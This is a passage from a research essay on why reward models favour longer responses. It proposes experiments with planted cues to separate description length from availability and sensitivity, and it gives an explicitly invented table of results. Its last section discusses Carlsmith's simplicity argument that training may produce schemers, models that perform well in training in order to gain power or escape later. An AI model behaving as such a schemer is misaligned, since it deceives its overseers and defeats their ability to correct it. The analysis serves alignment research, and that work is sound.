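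Description length can hardly explain these failures. Specifying the hidden subset takes log₂ of the number of possible subsets, which is 8.0 bits when d is 10 and 9.9 bits when d is 12. The transformer saw 2.56 million fresh examples, and knowing the rule would shorten the encoding of each by one bit, so the extra two bits would make almost no difference to an ideal compressor. The MLP also learned the same rules much more easily. A version with about 2,000 parameters learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters had difficulty with 8. The networks also differed in regularisation and learning rate, so the gap isn't due to architecture alone. It does show that a rule's short description is a poor guide to whether a particular network will learn it in the time available.

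Paren also set five weak features, each right 60% of the time, against one perfectly predictive feature of up to 14 bits. A majority vote of the weak features is right 68% of the time. After training on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they mostly failed to use the perfect feature on new data when it had 10 or more bits. The MLP improved when it trained on fresh examples, but the transformer often did worse. But with only two features and at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the better feature, although the transformer had a larger training budget.

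Paren uses the number of bits in a feature as a proxy for its availability, and remarks that different measures of simplicity probably agree closely except on specially constructed functions. This is why ordinary preference data can't separate availability from description length, and it is the main argument for planting artificial cues.

Unlike Paren's features, the parity of a word count depends on every word rather than a hidden subset, so the program that computes it needs no list and is the same length whether a response has 60 words or 600. The secret-list cue is closer to Paren's design but has a much larger subset to specify.

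### The objection from sensitivity

As with the third-word rule, a reward model might ignore the even word count because the cue is sensitive to small edits, not because its availability is low. Adding or deleting any word reverses the parity but rarely changes which of two responses is longer. Replacing one word with another affects neither cue. But a transformer reads tokens, which either start a word or continue one. If each token counts as 1 when it starts a word and 0 otherwise, the even word count becomes the standard parity function.

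Transformers can compute parity but have particular trouble learning it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a single layer cannot compute parity but two can, and gives a four-layer construction that works under realistic conditions. Reward models have dozens of layers, so depth is not the obstacle. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that when a transformer does compute parity on long inputs, tiny random changes to its parameters usually turn it into a much less sensitive function. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to find and keep such a solution.

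In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that sensitivity matters. They trained transformers on inputs with random bit errors and constructed cases where a less sensitive function did nearly as well as the true one on the noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive function.

A simple calculation connects sensitivity with availability. Suppose a network overlooks each word independently with probability q. Its parity for a response of n words is correct if it has overlooked an even number of them, which happens with probability

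½ + ½(1 − 2q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 57%, barely better than guessing. The same errors would almost never make a 180-word response seem shorter than a 60-word one. Parity is hard to read from an approximate count because it is sensitive, so this cue can't fully separate sensitivity from difficulty of reading.

The experimenter can vary the difficulty, however. "An even number of sentences" is

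`1-x.count('.')%2`

for responses in which full stops only end sentences. At 128 bits, it is about as short as the rule for words, and with six sentences and the same 1% error rate the parity would be right 94% of the time. If a reward model relies on the parity of sentences but not of words, program length is not the reason, although availability and sensitivity both remain possible.

Parity may be available in some models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that some models trained to follow a sequence of rearrangements of three objects computed the parity of the sequence by roughly the second layer. In a model with position vectors, parity may also be easy to read if nearly every word is a single token, because the vectors for even positions can differ systematically from those for odd ones. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring could count the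 words in writing, and *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that written reasoning makes parity much easier to learn. The predictions here therefore apply only to models that score a response directly.

### A smooth cue hidden by tokenisation

To remove sensitivity as an explanation, the experimenter needs a cue that is short to state and changes only gradually with the text, but is still hard to read. The share of words whose third letter is a vowel fits this description. For two responses with the same number of words, comparing counts is enough:

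`sum(w[2:3]in[*'aeiou']for w in x.split())`

This rule takes 41 characters, or 328 bits, about three times as long as the rule for length. At 65% predictivity, it saves as many bits as it takes to state after about 5,000 pairs, so a compressor with 10,000 pairs should still use it.

Changing one word in a response of n words changes the share by at most 1/n. Hahn and Rofin's examples include a function of this kind, the mean of n bits, which has an average sensitivity of 1/n, compared with n for parity. Their theory gives no reason to expect the share to be hard for a transformer.

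The difficulty comes from tokenisation. A language model receives a common word as a single numbered token, without its letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tried to predict the letters of words from the token vectors of four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe failed. A non-linear one identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in the three models with large vocabularies, but did steadily worse on later letters. Llama-3-8B still spelled 94% of the words correctly when prompted, so the models do contain the information. Their later layers reconstruct the letters as the model writes them. A reward model doesn't have to spell anything, so its last hidden state probably doesn't record how many words have a vowel as their third letter.

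The best comparison for this cue is the share of words whose *first* letter is a vowel. Replacing `w[2:3]` with `w[:1]` shortens the program by one character and leaves the sensitivity about the same, but first letters should be easier to read. If a reward model relies on first letters much more than on third letters, program length and sensitivity are unlikely to explain why. The experimenter has to confirm that first letters are easier to read by measuring both cues' code lengths from the last hidden state, because Hiraoka and Inui probed single words, not whole responses.

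To plant the cue, the experimenter swaps synonyms such as "clean", which has a vowel as its third letter, and "wash", which does not. One version of a 60-word response might contain 24 words whose third letter is a vowel (40%), and the other 12 (20%). The swaps must draw on many different words, or the model could learn that "clean" is good without learning anything about spelling. Even then, it might memorise a long list of words. Warstadt and colleagues guarded against this by using different key words in training and testing. The same precaution works here, because only a model that has learned the spelling rule will apply it to new words.

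### Matching predictivity, frequency and range

Two cues are comparable only if they are equally predictive and distinguish the responses equally often. If the sentiment of the two responses differed in only a fifth of the pairs, the sentiment cue would save 130 bits over the dataset instead of 660. A parity cue that rare would save less than the 144 bits needed to describe it. The simplest solution is to plant the cue in every pair, so that one response always has an even count and the other an odd one.

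How predictive a cue is also matters. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned by reinforcement learning to use a search tool whenever a formatting marker appeared in the prompt. They learned this when the marker was paired with the tool in at least 80% of the training examples that contained it, but largely did not at 70% and below. Reward training may not have the same threshold, but at 65% a reward model might ignore every cue except length, which would make the other cues impossible to compare. A pilot at 65%, 80% and 90% would show whether this happens.

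Raising predictivity also changes what description length predicts. At 90%, a cue saves 0.53 bits per pair, or 5,300 over 10,000 pairs. That is more than the 2,000 bits needed to describe the secret list, so a compressor would use the list too. Cutting the dataset to 3,000 pairs reduces the saving to about 1,600 bits, and a compressor would again use only the short cues. The ideal weight also rises from 0.619 to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197, so the experimenter has to measure excess reliance against the new weight.

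Range is harder to match, because a gap of 120 words is much easier to notice than one extra word. An experimenter can use this difference by making every pair in a dataset differ by exactly one word, at lengths from 60 to 180. The longer response has an even count half the time, so the same type of edit can create either cue. The program for length doesn't change, but if the hidden state records length in proportion to the number of words, the signal is 120 times weaker than with a 120-word gap. By the earlier formula for a linear head, learning would start 120², or 14,400, times more slowly. The head would also need a weight 120 times as large, which adds about 7 bits to its description.

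Datasets with length gaps of 1, 5, 25 and 120 words would therefore be a form of amplification for text. Each gap needs its own dataset, because a model that gives every extra word the same value can't produce the same ideal lead for different gaps. If reliance on length falls steeply as the gap shrinks, program length is not the cause. A probe has to check that the network can still recover which response is longer, since it may lose a one-word difference.

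The starting model may also be biased. For example, a model trained to be a cheerful assistant might score positive text more highly before any training on preference pairs. The experimenter can reverse each cue in half of the training runs, so that negative sentiment, fewer words or an odd count predicts the preferred response. To remove any constant bias, the experimenter can then subtract the average lead in the reversed runs from the average lead in the normal runs and halve the result.

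### Checking that each cue is learnable alone

A reward model that ignores a cue may be unable to learn it. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, show how to check this. They made small black-and-white images in which either the pattern in which the pixels were spread or a combination of three symbols identified one of three classes. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on the symbols alone, classified every test image correctly. Networks needed an average of 849 passes over the data to learn the symbols, compared with 95 for the pixel pattern. When both cues were present in training, the network scored 96% on images with only the pattern and 33%, the chance rate, on images with only the symbols. The network could therefore learn the symbols, but didn't when a cue it could learn faster was available. When 23% of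 the patterns indicated the wrong class, the network used both cues.

The control for the reward model is a dataset in which one cue predicts every label and nothing else predicts any. Warstadt and colleagues set a minimum score on such controls and excluded any model that failed either of the two controls relevant to a comparison. The test pairs should use new prompts and, for the sentiment and spelling cues, new words. It makes sense to run the control twice, once with the single pass over the data that reward training normally uses and once with many passes.

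| Result of the control | How to use the cue |
|---|---|
| Learned in one pass | Compare it with length directly |
| Learned only after many passes | Compare it with length after one pass and again after many |
| Never learned | Replace it with an easier version, such as the parity of sentences |

The most useful of these is a cue that the network learns only after many passes. The network can represent the rule, and the description is short, so if the network doesn't use the cue after one pass, the likely reason is that it learns the cue slowly. The control also provides a learning curve for each cue, which the experimenter can compare with the code length measured before training. If the network is slow to learn a cue with a low code length, or quick to learn one with a high code length, the probe has missed part of what makes that cue available.

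## What each pattern of results would confirm or rule out

The complexity measures fall into two groups. *Text-based* measures, which keep the same value when an experimenter alters the network, are program length, the random-parameter bound with complexity taken from the text, a parameter count from an outside family of networks, and sensitivity to changes in the text. *Network-based* measures, which change with the network, are code length, the actual probability under random parameters, a parameter count from the network's own family, and learning speed. The table shows which measures could still explain length bias after each result, provided the experimenter has excluded the alternatives in the last column.

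| Result | Could still explain it | Cannot explain it alone | Exclude first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance falls as length gets harder to read | Network-based measures | Text-based measures | Lost information; a damaged model |
| Reliance stays the same although code length rose | Text-based measures | Network-based measures | An unclosed route to length; too few runs |
| Reliance falls after one pass but recovers with longer training | Learning speed | Text-based measures; code length as a lasting influence | Overfitting; a network that made length readable again |
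| Reliance moves to another cue | Network-based measures | Text-based measures | A new cue that acts as a stand-in for length |
| The model adopts sentiment and ignores the even word count | Code length, learning speed, sensitivity | Program length | Too little training to learn parity; a starting preference for positive text |
| The model adopts the even word count and ignores sentiment | Program length | Code length, learning speed, sensitivity | An easy route to parity |

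### Reliance falls

Suppose the average lead of the longer response falls from 0.62 to 0.39. If a flexible probe can now identify the longer response in only 90% of pairs, the ideal learner's lead falls by the same amount, and the result supports neither explanation. If the probe still identifies the longer response in nearly every pair and the quality lead is unchanged, the result counts against the text-based measures, because none of them changed.

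Reliance may also fall only partway. If excess reliance drops from 0.30 to 0.12, availability accounts for at least 0.18 of it. The other 0.12 could come from the rule's short description or from length information that the manipulation left easy to read. A stronger manipulation can help decide between these. If the remainder shrinks further, availability also accounts for the additional drop.

### Reliance stays the same

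An unchanged lead is informative only if there was excess reliance to begin with. If a model's lead is 0.62 in both conditions, it has made the best use of the data in each, and there is no excess to explain. Even when there is an excess, five seeds per condition may be too few to detect its loss. With the variation assumed earlier, the confidence interval is about ±0.15, so an observed change of zero is compatible with the loss of most of an excess of 0.20.

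The most likely alternative explanation is that the model can still get the feature through a route the experiment left open, such as the causal mask, and that a probe of the frozen network missed it. Measuring the code length with an unfrozen copy of the network should reveal such a route.

A probe may also be a poor guide to which features training will use. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 project involving the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. In the training passages, two properties always occurred together, such as Spanish with computer code and English with prose. The test passages separated them to show which property the classifier had learned. The 37 properties gave 1,326 of these contests. A single strength score for each property, like a chess rating, predicted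 the winner in 92.4% of held-out pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. But the fine-tuning scores correlated only weakly with the probe scores.

The write-up gives its overall story about an 80% chance of being correct, and its experiments measured which property a probe adopts, not the code length of each property. Still, if a probe changes but reliance does not, the result makes it harder to infer that availability doesn't matter. Fine-tuning strength also followed differences in the network's activations more closely at the token where the model gives its answer than on average over the passage (a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.63). Experiments on reward models should therefore measure activations at the token that the head scores.

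### Reliance falls only early in training

If the length lead is lower after one pass but catches up later, learning speed is the best remaining explanation. Learning speed would be enough to explain length bias in practice, since reward models usually train for one pass. But the lead could also catch up because overfitting enlarged every lead, which the ratio of the length lead to the quality lead would show, or because the network made length readable again, which repeated probing during training would show.

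Lower reliance on a feature may persist because training is unfinished. Paren checked accuracy on both the training data and new data to separate slow optimisation from poor generalisation. When Paren lengthened training in proportion to dataset size, to about 320 passes over each example, the transformer's disadvantage on larger datasets shrank but did not vanish. If a difference persists through one longer run, that is therefore weak evidence that it is permanent.

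A model can also appear to ignore a cue because it has learned almost nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, this may have happened when the correct cue was an even number of spaces and much of the training data contradicted the spurious cue. Reward dropped sharply on prompts that contained both cues, possibly because the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. A reward model that gives every response nearly the same score would have a small length lead for a similar reason, but its quality lead would also be small. Experimenters should report such runs instead of discarding them, because they may be most common where length is hardest for the model to detect.

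### Reliance moves to another cue

If the coefficient for length falls and the one for list items rises, the model may have switched from length to list items, or it may be using list items to estimate length. Test pairs in which the shorter response has more list items can show that the model follows list items, but not why. Changing the training data is a better check. If list items predict the label only because they correlate with length, removing that correlation from the training set should remove the model's reliance on them.

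The feature a reward model uses in place of length can be evidence of which kind of feature it favors. An experimenter could hide length in a dataset where positive sentiment and whether the word count is even are equally good substitutes. The model should shift to word count if it is biased toward features that short programs can compute, and to sentiment if it is biased toward readable cues.

Some of the reliance may move to a cue that nobody measured. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces, the networks classified images like those in training perfectly, but ethnicity, gender and age together did not explain this, which suggested that the networks were using an unlabelled cue. In a reward model, the equivalent sign would be a gap in the regression. For example, if longer responses score 0.9 points higher in ordinary pairs of equal quality, and the listed cues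 account for only 0.5, something else explains the other 0.4.

### Parity against sentiment

A model that adopts sentiment and ignores the even word count has learned a rule of about 5,700 bits instead of one of 144. Program length can't explain that if the model can learn the even word count alone in the same training time. If it can't, the result shows that parity is hard to learn. That is still evidence for learning speed, but it doesn't show that the model relies on sentiment when it could use either rule. Sensitivity could explain the result in either case. The comparison between first and third letters can exclude it, because those cues are about equally sensitive.

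The reverse result would be the most surprising, since nearly every other measure predicts against it, and it would also deserve the most suspicion. The network might read parity from position vectors, or the edits that planted the cue might have left some other trace, such as an extra "some" in the preferred response. The experimenter should repeat the test with a different kind of edit and measure the code length of parity again. If parity is hard to read and the model adopts it anyway, availability is not a general explanation of which cues reward models use.

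### The objection that a new network is a new language

Description length can also explain the first result in the table. A rule's description length depends on the language used to express it, and a network's representation is a kind of language. Adding random position offsets to a transformer or changing its pooling rule changes how it represents text. "Longer is better" then takes longer to describe than it did in the original network, so a preference for short descriptions predicts that reliance on response length will fall.

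This reply is consistent, but it changes the theory. In the section "Simplicity arguments for scheming" of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that rewrites what a network does from the number of parameters the network uses to do it. The defender has moved from the first idea to something like the second. Description length in the network's own language is close to what code length measures, so it is no longer a rival to availability. The original argument was that anyone can see that "longer is better" is a simple rule, because it fits on one line. If simplicity is measured in the network's language, nobody can judge how simple the rule is without first examining the network.

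The defender could try to keep a fixed language and argue that the manipulation made the program longer in that language too. For random offsets, the increase is easy to calculate. Let p and q be the lists of position indices for two responses to the same prompt. Without offsets, the test for the longer response is

`p[-1]>q[-1]`

and with separate offsets it is

`p[-1]-p[0]>q[-1]-q[0]`

The second program is 10 characters, or 80 bits, longer. A cue with 65% predictivity saves that many bits within about 1,200 pairs, so an ideal compressor with 10,000 pairs would still use length. Reliance on length would fall sharply only if description length were measured in a language where subtraction takes many bits to express. That may be true of a particular transformer, but description length would then again be measured in the transformer's own language.

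The reply becomes empty if the defender fits the description language to the results. Any set of probabilities defines a code in which an outcome of probability P takes −log₂ P bits. If models adopt the length rule in half of all runs before a manipulation and in a sixteenth of them afterwards, the defender can choose a language in which the rule grew from 1 bit to 4, but that only restates the result. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes the general point that if the language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". Network-based description length avoids the problem if the experimenter measures it before reward training, because predictions based on it can then turn out to be wrong.

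Some designs leave the defender little room, because they barely change the description in any fixed language.

| Design | Change or difference in a fixed language | Can a defender of program length explain a large fall in reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the length direction by 4 or 1/4 | About 2 bits | No, unless the code charges heavily for large weights |
| Reducing the length gap from 120 words to 1 | None for the program; about 7 bits for the head's weight | No |
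| Third letters compared with first letters | 8 bits | No |
| Even word count compared with length | 32 bits | No, but sensitivity might explain it |
| Separate compared with shared offsets | About 80 bits | No |
| Random gaps or different pooling | Hard to calculate | Possibly |

The first row is the cleanest test because the edit changes only the strength of one direction in the final hidden state, while the text and labels stay the same. Matched cues keep the whole network fixed instead, so a change of description language can't explain the result. The defender can still answer that the network's language was never Python, but that means giving up the claim that we can tell how simple a rule is from the rule alone.

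### A constructed set of results

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the inference. An experimenter freezes a language model, scales its length direction by 1/4, 1 or 4, and trains a reward head for one pass over the constructed training set of 10,000 pairs. The head has one hidden layer because Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias towards available features in linear networks. Every condition uses the same five seeds.

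| | α = 1/4 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length of 1,000 length labels | 420 bits | 240 bits | 180 bits |
| Final loss of a flexible probe, per label | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Average quality lead | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Excess reliance, seed 1 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Seed 2 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Seed 3 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Seed 4 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Seed 5 | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
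| Mean excess reliance | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The first three results are checks on the edit. The flexible probe's final loss is the same in each column, so the edit destroyed no information. The quality lead barely changes, so the model can still judge responses. The code length changes in the intended direction, although this change might not show up if the probe rescales its inputs before training.

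The unedited model has an excess reliance of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10, so there is an excess to explain. For the same seeds, excess reliance rises by 0.38 ± 0.11 from the first column to the second and by 0.35 ± 0.07 from the second to the third. A rule that reads length from this direction already has to specify the direction, so undoing the edit adds only one number to its description. Even if that number takes 32 bits, it would save as many bits as it adds within about 500 pairs. A preference for short programs therefore can't explain the total increase of 0.73 points.

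Comparing only α = 1 with α = 1/4 would have given weaker evidence, because any edit to a network might reduce its reliance on a cue. With three levels, that explanation is less plausible because one edit lowers reliance and the other raises it. Scaling an unrelated direction by the same amounts should leave excess reliance near 0.22, and that result would remove most of the remaining doubt.

The graded response also contradicts a compromise between the two explanations, in which training picks the shortest rule among those the network can read at all. Length is readable in every column, so the compromise predicts three equal means, but the means differ. If reliance changes steadily with each halving of α, availability would have to fall to roughly α = 0.45 to remove the excess reliance. Three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, however, so two more levels would be worth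 running.

The table doesn't show whether availability has a lasting effect. If the experimenter continued to 16 passes and all three means settled at 0.20, learning speed would explain the differences after one pass but not the excess that remains. Description length would be one possible explanation for that excess, and the next test would use matched cues.

### What follows for arguments about learned goals

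Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. The simplicity argument for expecting schemers is that training favours simple models, and schemers can have simpler goals than other models. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training can select the simplest of them. A model that doesn't scheme needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly and harmlessly, which may be complicated. One version of the argument, which Carlsmith attributes to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, adds up the complexity of a model's knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

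Carlsmith thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be tiny. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so leaving one out of the goal saves at most a millionth of the network. The actual saving is smaller, because a schemer needs the concepts of honesty and reward anyway to do well in training. A simpler goal can therefore save only on the parameters used to point to a concept the model already has. A 50-bit label can pick out any of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

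This calculation matters for the length experiment because it shares an assumption with the defence of description length, that how easily a network can point to a concept depends on how the network stores it, not on how long the concept takes to define. If availability turned out to explain length bias, that would support the assumption. It would also remove one reason to think that a goal is likely because it can be stated briefly. If "maximize hydrogen", Carlsmith's example, were the simplest long-term goal, a strong preference for simple goals would predict it even in a model trained only to collect gold coins. An availability account would not predict this. It might instead favour concepts that training makes prominent, including the intended goal, reward itself and some goals that lead to scheming.

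Belrose and Pope reject the simplicity argument altogether. They complain that "simple" may just mean "likely", and they also offer a parody of the argument. A network that memorises its training data could compute something very simple, such as a constant, on all other inputs, so a preference for simplicity should produce networks that fail on new data. Trained networks usually don't. Carlsmith replied in a comment on their essay that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function does not seem simple. That reply looks right for program length, since the program would need some way to recognise the training examples. The complaint about the word "simple" is harder to answer, and the length experiment has the same problem with descriptions in a network's own language.

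Both sides agree that evidence about what training favours would count for more than arguments from definitions. Belrose and Pope believe the evidence already points against scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. The property they describe is close to the sensitivity measure. If reward models ignored sensitive cues that were otherwise easy to learn, that would give their argument some support, though a schemer's behaviour could depend on an internal estimate of its chances of escaping that changes gradually.

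Evidence from length bias is limited because length is a property of the text that a reward model reads, and the model can use it without having any goal. Rankings of surface cues may also not extend to more abstract properties. In *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the language of a passage was among the strongest properties, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest, although harmfulness competed better in a model with 27 billion parameters. The experiment can therefore provide a counterexample to the general premise that training favours whatever has the shortest description, but it can't show which goals a more capable system would learn. A result favouring program length also wouldn't show that schemers' goals have shorter descriptions.

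Not every argument for scheming depends on simplicity. *Scheming AIs* describes a model that picks up a long-term goal because it happens to correlate with reward, and later realises that performing well in training would protect that goal. In another story, a model that already understands its situation has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent changes the goal to the nearest one that earns more, and because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be close. Both stories concern the path that training takes. The main doubt about the second is whether small steps that each improve the reward could turn an ordinary goal into a scheming one. If reward models rely on response length mainly because they learn it quickly, that would be a reason to pay more attention to the path of training and less to the description length of the final rule.
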